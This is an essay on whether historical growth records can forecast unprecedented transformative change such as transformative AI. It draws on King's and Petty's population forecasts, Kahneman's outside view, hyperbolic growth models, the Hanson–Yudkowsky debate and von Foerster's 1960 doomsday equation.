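# Whether historical trends can guide forecasts of unprecedented transformative change

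## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Forecasters use records of the past to estimate how many people a country will hold, how large its economy will become, or when a technology will reach a given level of performance. It is harder to defend using such records to forecast a change in how society works and grows, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring a change of that size. They disagree about whether anyone can learn its likelihood, date or character from thousands of years of economic growth or from the history of earlier inventions. The industrial revolution is a useful test case because it had no close precedent and careful people were making long-range forecasts shortly before it began.

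### A forecast from the 1690s

Gregory King, an English herald, used tax records and parish registers to estimate England's population around 1700 at 5.5 million. He reckoned that it had taken about 435 years to double and would take about 600 years to double again, reaching 7.35 million in 1900 and 11 million in 2300. A later edition of Sir William Petty's *Essays on Mankind and Political Arithmetic* reprints King's figures, published in 1699, alongside Petty's similar calculations from the 1680s. King must have included Wales, because he gave the kingdom's area as about 39 million acres, and PastPlace, a site for historical statistics, lists 37.3 million acres for England and Wales together in 1901. That year's census, reproduced in Vision of Britain's *Population and Rates of Increase*, counted 32,527,843 people there, more than four times King's forecast for 1900. The population had passed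 his figure for 2300 during the nineteenth century.

King's guess that growth would slow hardly mattered. Had he kept the old doubling time of 435 years, he would have reached 7.6 million. A forecaster of economic output would also have guessed too low, even with data that nobody had at the time. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts the growth of English output at 0.22% a year from the 1270s to 1700. At that rate, the economy would have been about 1.6 times as large by 1900. Broadberry's rates for the years after 1700 (1.31% a year in Great Britain to 1870, then 1.9% in the United Kingdom) compound to roughly a sixteenfold increase by 1900. A forecaster using only the half-century before 1700, when output grew by 0.78% a year, would have come closer, with a factor of nearly five, but would have had to explain why those fifty years deserved more weight than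 the four centuries before them.

This kind of exercise is called a *back-test*. It fits a method to data up to a past date and checks it against what came next. King went wrong because of what is usually called a *structural break*, a change in the process that produces the data, after which relations fitted to the old data no longer hold. Extending a trend can still give accurate forecasts. The statisticians of the 1890s assumed that the population would keep growing as it had from 1881 to 1891, and their estimate differed from the 1901 census by 144,231 people, less than half of one per cent. But the census report warned that the same assumption often gave very misleading results for single towns.

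### "Transformative" and "without precedent"

*Transformative change* means a change in how society works and grows that is comparable in size to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), introduced this comparison to the debate about AI. It applied the word "transformative" to AI that sets off a transition at least that large. His colleague Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In ordinary speech, a new telephone can be transformative, but the definition requires something closer to the sixteenfold growth of the British economy. Such a change need not look fast to those who live through it. By Broadberry's figures,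 British output per person grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870.

The common measure of the world economy is *gross world product* (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. According to HumanProgress, a website of long-run statistics, GWP has grown by an average of slightly more than 3% a year since 1900. *Explosive growth* means GWP growth of more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

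Whether a change has a precedent is a separate question from how large it is. The first powered aircraft did something no machine had done before, but world output kept growing much as it had. After 1800, the English population nearly quadrupled within a century. That growth was far greater than any in King's records, but it was not new in kind, since births had outnumbered deaths before.

Whether a change is unprecedented also depends on how one describes it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, counts at least two marked accelerations of the human economy in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and the industrial. If machines that plan better than people caused another, it would be at least the third marked acceleration of growth but the first caused by such machines.

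### Whether, when and what

A forecast of transformative change can address whether the change will come, when, and what it will be like. Writers often fail to separate these questions, although the past may help answer one and not the others.

Petty's work on London shows that a forecast can be right that a trend will end but wrong about when. He found that the city had doubled in about 40 years, while England as a whole took about 360. If both rates had continued, London would have held 10.7 million people by 1842 and the entire country only 10.9 million, which would have left almost nobody to grow the food. Petty concluded that London's growth had to stop before then, after a peak of about 5.4 million in 1800. He was right that the city could not go on doubling every 40 years, but wrong about the date and height of the peak. In 1901 the County of London, a much larger area than Petty's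 city, held 4.5 million. His arithmetic also could not show what life in an industrial capital would be like.

Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* separates the first two questions, whether transformative AI will come and when. He expects it to come if science and computing continue to advance, because human brains are numerous and do not seem to need rare materials, so people should at some point be able to reproduce their key functions artificially. This argument does not rely on a trend. To estimate the date, he uses quantities that change fairly regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, because no measure of how "transformative" AI has become goes up year by year. He compares this to heating water. At 150° Fahrenheit there are no bubbles, but someone who has watched the temperature climb from 70° can estimate when it will reach 212° and boil.

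The comparison works because we already know the boiling point. His other example, the early weeks of COVID-19, also relies on prior knowledge. In January 2020 cases were few but growing exponentially, and some people foresaw full hospitals and closed schools by extending the curve. They could do so partly because people had seen in earlier epidemics what large numbers of infections do to a hospital. With transformative AI, the trend in the underlying quantity may be clear while people still disagree about which level matters and what happens when it is reached.

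### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year of work he asked the members to write down how long they would need to finish a draft. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also judged this team to be slightly below average, and it took eight more years to finish the book. Fox's own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's because it had not occurred to him to connect what he knew about other teams with the prospects of his own.

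The team's first estimates were an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case, here the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's second answer was an *outside view*, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. The past cases that a forecaster compares with the current one are the *reference class*. An outcome's *base rate* is how often it occurred in that class, here a failure rate of 40%. Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point, which the forecaster adjusts for what is special about the case. He also says that the near-perfect match between Fox's range and the actual eight years was a fluke and not evidence for the method.

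*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report to the US military's research agencies that became a journal article in 1979, gives the general argument. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 40%. People who think through a plan step by step tend to underestimate this combined chance. The completion times of past buildings already reflect the delays that occurred, whatever their causes.

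Kahneman and Tversky also gave a rule for combining the two kinds of information:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* measures how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of its type average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. A forecast should stay closer to the average when the outcome is less predictable.

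They recognized that the rule will almost never predict an outcome beyond everything in the record, which is a problem for anyone forecasting unprecedented change. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, and that this is usually not worth it. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less convincing for someone who faces a single event with very large consequences, where a false alarm and a missed warning may do quite different amounts of harm.

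The outside view earned its reputation with repeated events. Many building projects, textbooks and novels have been completed, so anyone can compare forecasts with results. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters accurately judged their own uncertainty about the next day's temperature, and attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback. In most other fields, when people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, it typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Kahneman and Tversky also described some problems as "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases to consult, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. For these, they wrote, an expert can rely only on the details of the case.

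They did suggest that changing the question can sometimes make cases comparable. For example, the percentages by which novel products overrun their budgets may be quite comparable even if their costs have nothing in common. Whether a similar change can work for transformative change depends on the choice of reference class.

Forecasters also use the labels "inside view" and "outside view" less consistently than the textbook account suggests. Roodman calls his model an outside view because he fits it to the whole record of world output, back to 10,000 BCE and beyond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of current methods, classes the extension of observable AI trends as inside-view reasoning, along with models built from technical details. Both uses make sense, because the economic record covers many earlier changes, while a trend in AI is part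 of the case being forecast. A forecaster who relies on trends is therefore not necessarily taking the outside view.

### Steady and accelerating growth

To extend a trend, a forecaster has to decide what about it has stayed constant. In *exponential growth*, the percentage growth rate is constant, and so is the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. In *superexponential growth*, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The two can look alike at first. The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time. One keeps doubling every 100 years, while the other's doubling time halves after each doubling.

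| Size | Years needed if each doubling takes 100 years | Years needed if the doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |

The steady quantity grows without limit but is finite at every date. The accelerating one passes every finite size before year 200, because its doubling times of 100, 50, 25, 12.5, ... years add up to 200. Its size after *t* years is 200 / (200 − *t*), which has no finite value at *t* = 200. This is an example of *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can become infinite, so a forecaster who finds such a curve in the data has to decide whether it points to a very large acceleration or only to a future break in the pattern.

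Growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite at any date. If successive doublings took 100, 50, 33⅓ and 25 years (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), each would be quicker than the last, but the total time they took would have no upper limit, so the quantity would always remain finite. Evidence that growth has sped up is therefore not enough to show that it follows a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date.

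Growth in world output has sped up over the last five centuries. HumanProgress puts it at about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.3% from then to 1900, and slightly more than 3% since, which means doubling times of about 230, 54 and 23 years. These rates could be points on a single accelerating curve, or they could reflect separate *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy grows at one roughly constant rate, such as the farming or the industrial era. Petty had met a related problem with population. No constant doubling time would take humanity from the eight survivors of Noah's Flood to the 320 million people he believed to be alive in 1682 and also fit the numbers in scripture along the way. "No one number will solve the phenomena," he wrote, and he drew up a table in which the doubling time lengthened from 10 years to 1,200.

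In the record of a single technology, a *discontinuity* is a sudden jump in performance, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. An advance that would have taken twenty years at that rate is a twenty-year discontinuity. One widely used measure of AI performance is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

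### The two positions

Those who think that the past can guide such forecasts point out that large accelerations have happened before and have left measurable records. Roodman uses the long record to challenge the expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, though not to overrule other evidence. That expectation also rests on history, particularly two centuries of steady growth in American output per person, so on this view forecasters must rely on the past and can only choose between longer and shorter stretches of it. People who agree that the past is informative can still expect very different futures, because they draw on different parts of the record. For example, one of the perspectives in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats AI as the successor of steam engines, electricity and computing, which spread through the whole economy and whose histories we know.

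Those who think the historical record is a poor guide argue that an unprecedented change alters the process that produced the record. On this view, a curve fitted to 10,000 years of output joins events that had little in common, and its smoothness is no reason to expect it to continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) gives a historian's version of the objection, which is that a single model of so many different developments has to explain the decisive events from within while also taking them as given from outside. Another version holds that if AI systems could improve themselves in a feedback loop, no earlier machine would be a fair comparison. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* contrasts this kind of "discontinuity" with the idea of continuity. Neither version implies that a large change will come, or when, so someone who rejects the historical record may expect a transformation within a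 few years, expect none, or decline to give a date.

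## The argument that an unprecedented change makes the past a poor guide

People who reject the historical record in this debate usually rely on a short argument, though they rarely set it out in full:

1. A forecast from a record assumes that the process behind the record will continue.
2. A transformative change alters that process.
3. The record therefore cannot forecast the change, or what follows it.

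Gregory King's forecast fits this pattern, since he took his figures from a farming country that later industrialised. But his failure shows only that one man using one record failed to foresee a break in the trend, whereas the argument is that no record could have helped him. Philosophers, economists and theorists of history have given reasons for different parts of this argument.

### Hume's doubt and Russell's chicken

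David Hume's *Enquiry* (1748) gives the most general support for the first premise. Hume separated truths like those of geometry, which hold whatever the world contains, from matters of fact, which could always have been otherwise. He wrote that we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Anyone who expects it to rise is assuming that the future will resemble the past, and without that assumption experience supports no conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains why the assumption is hard to justify. Nobody can prove it by logic alone, because it could be false, and anyone who defends it by its past success is already assuming it.

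Hume's doubt is too general to settle a question about transformative change. It applies equally to economic growth and to tomorrow's sunrise, so anyone who expects the sun to rise cannot use it to dismiss the growth record. An objector needs a specific reason to expect the process that produces growth to change, and the second premise has to supply that reason.

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave the best-known example of a record that misleads. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell concluded that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature", a narrower lesson than the warning against all extrapolation that the story is often used to give. The farmer fattened each bird and then killed it, so anyone with records of earlier flocks could have predicted the chicken's death to within a few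 weeks. John Stuart Mill had asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a firm conclusion when in other cases a vast number prove very little. The chicken's hundreds of days of feeding were weaker evidence than the fate of a few other chickens because they were all stages of a single process and did not show how it ended. Whether history can guide forecasts of transformative change therefore depends largely on whether it contains comparable processes whose outcomes are known.

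### One record, many extrapolations

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a problem that remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Suppose the date is the start of 2100. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both patterns. Someone who extends the green pattern expects emeralds first examined in 2100 to be green, while someone who extends the grue pattern expects them to be blue.

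Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He thought we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in predictions. Entrenchment depends on past practice, so it helps least where people have made few similar predictions before.

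Forecasters face a milder version of the problem when they choose a curve. Mark Fisher and John Severini describe one such dispute in *Making AI Inevitable*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but that successive technologies together produce unending exponential growth. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks that the overall record is itself the middle of an S-curve. The mathematics explains why data may not settle such a dispute. On the standard (logistic) S-curve, the growth rate is

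growth rate = *r* × (1 − size / ceiling)

where *r* is the initial rate. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the initial rate, and at 10% of its ceiling it grows at 90%. With ordinary measurement errors, nobody could tell it from an exponential until much later. Nor does choosing the more cautious curve guarantee a good forecast. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to stabilise at around 72%. The American share has since passed 90%.

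So a forecaster who assumes that "the process will continue" has to say what about it will stay the same, whether they expect steady growth of 3% a year or extend an accelerating curve.

### Why economic relations break

Economists have studied breaks in more detail, because their models often fail at them. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why a relation that has held for decades can fail as soon as a government tries to use it. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

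unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose also that people have expected 2% inflation throughout the period on record. An economist who plots the data will find a line, unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and advise the government that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%. The government tries it, people learn to expect 6%, and unemployment stays at 5%. The line described the old data accurately, but it depended on people expecting 2% inflation, and the policy changed what they expected.

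Lucas accepted that relations of this kind can work well in the short run while policy stays the same. To judge a new policy, he wanted models built on features that the policy would not change, above all people's preferences and the available technology. A forecaster of transformative AI is in a harder position than Lucas's economist, because the technology itself would change.

The British econometrician David Hendry and his longtime collaborator Michael Clements found that the breaks that damage forecasts most are shifts in the average level around which a series moves. Other changes in a model's parameters can be large without causing systematic errors. An invented example shows why a shift in the average is so harmful. A series has always tended to return to an average of 2, closing half the gap in each period. The average then jumps to 5. One forecaster keeps using the old model, and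 another predicts that the next value will equal the last one.

| Period after the shift | Actual value | Error of the old model | Error of repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4.81 | 1.50 | 0.19 |

Neither forecaster predicts the jump. Afterwards, the old model makes the same error every time because it predicts a partial return to an average that no longer exists, while the cruder method soon becomes accurate again. A break can therefore ruin a forecast based on the long record but barely affect one based on the latest data, which counts against the sweeping form of the third step. This advantage depends on how fast the change happens, though. World output figures are annual, so a transformation that took two years would provide only two new data points.

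### A change with no earlier stages

In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, goes further than the economists. He argues that modern historical thinking treats change as development, in which a nation, or humanity as a whole, passes through different conditions but remains the same subject, so its past helps to explain its future. Since the Second World War, people have also come to expect changes that do not fit this picture, among them nuclear destruction, ecological collapse and the creation of beings that surpass humans. Such beings would not be a later stage of humanity or of anything else with a history. Simon concludes that we cannot understand these changes as a continuation of history.

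This is mainly an account of how people now imagine the future, and it gives no reason to think that such a change is likely. It bears more on what a transformed world would be like than on whether or when the transformation would happen. If the main actors in that world were new kinds of beings, studies of how people lived through industrialisation might be of little use in predicting how they would live. But past evidence can help show whether something new is possible. Nuclear weapons were new in kind and the history of warfare held no evidence that they could work, yet physicists in 1939 had good reason to think a chain reaction possible because they had already measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases.

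### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these issues on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson had grouped a few past jumps in growth, including the beginnings of farming and industry, and used them to forecast another. Yudkowsky thought this approach relied on surface similarities.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, compared reasoning from surface resemblance to pouring water on the ground to bring rain. A computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to make the transistors carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus, and it would work just as well if nobody had ever built one. On his account, arguing from resemblance is safe when the cases have the same underlying causes, as with one year's Christmas shopping and the next. It becomes unreliable when the cases differ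 more, particularly if the forecaster has a motive for choosing one comparison over another.

Yudkowsky's main example has held up poorly, as a commenter on the post later pointed out. He mocked people who expected a neural network to think because it was built somewhat like a brain, and wrote that nothing would happen, but neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems. He was still right that sharing one property does not guarantee sharing another, and today's networks owe a great deal to training methods and computing power that their likeness to a brain does not explain. But the rough analogy was a better guide here than his own view of the causes, which he had trusted more.

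In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson rejected the distinction between surface and deep similarities. He argued that every comparison ignores some details and keeps others, and that which ones matter depends on the purpose. If a hammer and a mask share a texture and colour, that is trivial to someone working out how hard the hammer is to carry, but central to someone choosing wall decorations. Hanson argued that the creation of machine minds will differ in detail from everything before it, but that we can still learn about it from earlier events. He thought that research on innovation and economic growth had already identified the features that matter.

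The disagreement became sharper over Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argued that human thought had been a main cause of this progress, and that every data point was recorded while human brains ran at the same speed. He argued that progress should speed up if minds a million times faster took over the research, but he did not say by how much or claim that the curve would stay exponential. He called this a "weak" inside view because it forecasts only a direction, in cases where knowledge of the causes strongly favours one answer. He admitted that he could not think of a historical case where this sort of reasoning had clashed with a trend.

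Petty's work on London is a modest example of such a clash. He trusted his reasoning about the food supply over the trend, and he predicted the right direction but got the numbers wrong, much as Yudkowsky's approach would suggest.

Hanson replied in *Test Near, Apply Far* that inventing new theories is far too easy. He argued that a theory should be applied to distant matters only after it has succeeded on familiar ones, where forecasts are frequent and results arrive soon. Elsewhere in the exchange, he noted that start-up companies can always explain why their sales will suddenly soar. An investor can construct a set of possible models in which half predict explosive success, but very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

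This is a strong argument against trusting a clever new theory but a weaker defence of established ones, because testing a theory on familiar cases does not show which part of it to apply to new ones. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Moore's law could describe how chips improve with time, with rising investment, or with the effort of researchers who think at a given speed. All three fit the record, but they give different forecasts once computers do the research. This is a practical example of Goodman's problem. Hanson offered his own model of growth with machine workers as an example of the approach he favoured. Yudkowsky answered that it left out minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions one could add to a well-tested model before it stopped being well tested. Hanson replied that simple models combine the number, speed and training of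 workers into a single quantity of labour, but he gave no rule for deciding when a tested model has become a new one.

Each also conceded something that weakens an extreme reading of his position. Yudkowsky used the first self-copying molecule as his example of a change that no earlier trend could have revealed, but granted that he probably would not have foreseen its consequences either. Hanson allowed that creatures watching the Earth before humans existed might not have had enough evidence to anticipate humans. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth jumps did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

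Hanson and Yudkowsky remained far apart on how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from almost no power to overwhelming power. By Hanson's summary, he put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Testing the argument

Calling a change "unprecedented" is not enough to establish the second premise. Hanson observed, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), that everything is new to us at some point and that we understand it through ideas formed from older things. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that a revolutionary rise in growth would need an unprecedented tool, such as machines with human-level intelligence, but he placed the rise itself in a series of earlier ones. To support the premise, an objector has to show that the forecast depends on the new features, not just remark that nobody has built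 such machines before. Yudkowsky at least attempts to show this with his point about the speed of thought.

A change can also alter a process at one level and leave a deeper one intact. Boiling changes how water behaves but not the laws that govern heat, which is why Karnofsky's observer can predict it from the temperature record. Similarly, a change that alters a process makes forecasts of what comes afterwards less reliable, but the record may still contain signs that the change is approaching. To rule this out, the objector must also claim that the causes of the change left no measurable traces or that nobody could have known how to interpret them. King's parish registers probably did lack such traces, but records of computing power and AI performance measure the things that many people expect to cause the change.

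History also contains earlier breaks, which forecasters can study as a class. This assumes only that breaks resemble one another in some respects, not that growth will continue as before. The weakness is that there are few cases. Seymour Fox could draw on many textbook teams, but the human economy has had perhaps two or three accelerations of the relevant size. They had different causes, and the evidence for the older ones is poor. A forecaster can conclude from them that growth rates can change greatly, but can hardly estimate how often or how quickly.

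People who make this argument sometimes overlook that if the past is no guide, it also provides no support for the forecast that the world economy will keep growing at about 3% a year. Someone who expects no transformation because history cannot predict one is still relying on history. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that expecting things to continue much as before also involves choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that count. One can defend that choice by noting that most predictions of a new world have failed, but this defense also relies on history.

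### Silence, wider odds or another method

Some experts respond to these difficulties by declining to forecast beyond a certain date. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to publish only what the evidence can support. It is less useful to a pension fund investing for forty years or a government planning power stations, because their decisions will depend on some view of the later period, even if it is unwritten. The argument also shows only that one kind of evidence may fail, not that no evidence exists.

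It gives better support to a wider spread of probabilities. A forecaster can separate the chance that the process continues from the chance that it breaks:

P(outcome) = P(continues) × P(outcome if it continues) + P(breaks) × P(outcome if it breaks)

Suppose that explosive growth by some date has a chance of one in a thousand if the old process continues, and one in four if it breaks. With a 20% chance of a break, the total is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 5%. In an illustrative case like this, almost all of the total can come from the possibility of a break, where the historical record is the weakest guide. Ignoring that possibility would give a figure fifty times lower, but including it requires estimates of how likely a break is and how likely explosive growth would be after one, and people can disagree widely about both.

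Lucas and Yudkowsky, in different ways, recommend reasoning from causes, but this also relies on the past. What we know about how researchers produce ideas, or how firms respond to cheaper labour, comes from experience, so Hume's doubt about inferring the future from the past still applies. A causal account does make explicit which relations have to survive the break, so that people can examine them one by one. However, forecasters can more easily persuade themselves with an account of causes than with a tally of cases. The argument from unprecedented change therefore supports considering a wider range of possible outcomes and paying closer attention to causes, but it doesn't justify refusing to forecast or expecting past trends to continue.

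### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's Department of Government, think that disagreements about AI's long-term effects rest more on views of history than on technical facts. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and they divide each camp into strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, are willing to make long-range forecasts but prefer a different curve from the transformationalists'. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

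Part of their evidence is that some of the reasoning is old. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science-fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a related argument based on the growth of computing. Adams and Vinge reached similar conclusions from very different data, so a general belief about the direction of history probably influenced them, but this does not show that present forecasts have the same basis.

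According to Fisher and Severini, every position on AI's long-term effects must answer three questions, openly or by assumption, and science cannot prove any of the answers:

- Can technology produce a non-biological intelligence, and could we tell if it had?
- Over what length of time is it appropriate to make technological predictions?
- Will technology keep developing exponentially, develop steadily or stagnate?

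They explain the last question as a race between new ideas and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and remains steady if the two keep pace, but if ideas grow faster, each advance makes the next one easier. They then argue that transformationalists bear a heavy burden, because anyone who believes that human-level AI is near must also believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will continue to advance exponentially. The strongest transformationalists must also be certain of all this.

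Not every position needs these answers. Yudkowsky expected a transformation because he thought AI would change how progress happens, so his forecast didn't require a constant historical process or a curve that stays exponential. Karnofsky's case that transformative AI will eventually arrive requires scientific progress to continue, but not at any particular rate. Forecasters can also partly avoid the first question. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI by the size of its effects, so a machine could qualify even if philosophers never agreed on whether it was intelligent.

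The standard of proof is also too high. Forecasters need only evidence that makes one answer more likely than another, and Fisher and Severini themselves provide some on the third question by citing studies showing that research productivity has been falling. This decline is measured, so new measurements could change the answer.

The burden also depends on how much someone claims. Certainty about the three propositions would be hard to defend. But if they were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 34% chance that all three were true, which is more than enough to concern a government. Fisher and Severini accept that the weaker form of the transformationalist view is easier to argue for. Skeptics face a similar burden when they make their own forecasts. Anyone confident that growth will stay close to its present rate for the rest of the century must also assume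 that the process behind it will last.

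## The growth record read as one accelerating curve

World output has not doubled at a steady pace, so extending its long-run trend means extending a trend in the growth rate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*. He listed how long each doubling of the world economy had taken since year 0, using estimates by the economist Bradford De Long. The table compares his rounded figures with doubling times calculated from the output series Roodman compiled, assuming steady growth between its dates.

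| Doubling since year 0 | Christiano's list: years taken | Year completed | Roodman's series: years taken | Year completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1000 | 1,085 | 1086 |
| 2nd | 600 | 1570 | 470 | 1555 |
| 3rd | 200 | 1765 | 230 | 1788 |
| 4th | 100 | 1860 | 90 | 1875 |
| 5th | 40 | 1900 | 33 | 1908 |
| 6th | 40 | 1940 | 32 | 1940 |
| 7th | 20 | 1960 | 24 | 1964 |
| 8th | 15 | 1975 | 16 | 1980 |
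| 9th | 20 | 1995 | 22 | 2002 |

In both series, the doubling time falls from about a thousand years to about fifteen and then stops falling. Both series build on the economic historian Angus Maddison's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this pattern than it looks.

Christiano expected the acceleration to resume, with the world economy doubling every few years at some point in the next 20 to 80 years. He conceded that extending such a curve is speculative, but thought it less so than extending forty years of slowing growth indefinitely. He measured time in doublings of output instead of years, which puts about half of history in the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A commenter on the post replied that world output had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate had fallen from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. Three doublings had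 normally been enough to raise the growth rate, so the recent slowdown is long even when measured in doublings.

### Why an accelerating curve reaches infinity

The simplest equation for growth that speeds up with size is

dy/dt = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*)

Here *y* is the size of the economy or population, dy/dt is the amount it adds per year, and *s* and *B* are constants. Dividing by *y* gives the percentage growth rate, *s* × *y*^*B*. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant and the curve is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

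To see where this leads, follow the quantity *y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as *y* grows. A little calculus shows that it falls by the same amount, *s* × *B*, every year. Something that starts above zero and falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero, and at that moment *y* is infinite. With *y*₀ as the starting size and *t* as the years since the start, the solution is

*y* = (*y*₀^(−*B*) − *s* × *B* × *t*)^(−1/*B*)

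and the time remaining at any point is

years left = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

Under this equation, an economy now growing at 3% a year reaches infinite output in 33 years if *B* is 1, 67 years if *B* is 0.5 and 333 years if *B* is 0.1. A small *B* postpones the date but does not remove it, because each doubling still takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* looked for this pattern in De Long's figures. It found that each time the economy doubled in size, its yearly increase grew by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which means a *B* of between 0.5 and 0.75. It then calculated when the trend at different times in the past implied the economy would become infinite. Growth between about 500 and 1000 CE implied a date around 2100. Growth between 1300 and 1950 implied a date in the late twentieth century, but the acceleration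 slowed and then reversed during that period.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from this equation concerned population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday* with animals in a confined space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger and eventually levels off. The researchers argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, in which case the growth rate could rise with the number of people.

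They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

With an exponent so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the years remaining halve. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the date in the paper's title. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The physicist Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that it was von Foerster's birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite, and used the equation to show that a population growing ever faster was heading for trouble.

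"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" takes its fit seriously. It calculates that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This resembles a back-test, but it compares the earlier estimates with the paper's own estimate, not with an observed event. It also assumes that Charlemagne would have used an equation that nobody would have thought of choosing until the later data were in.

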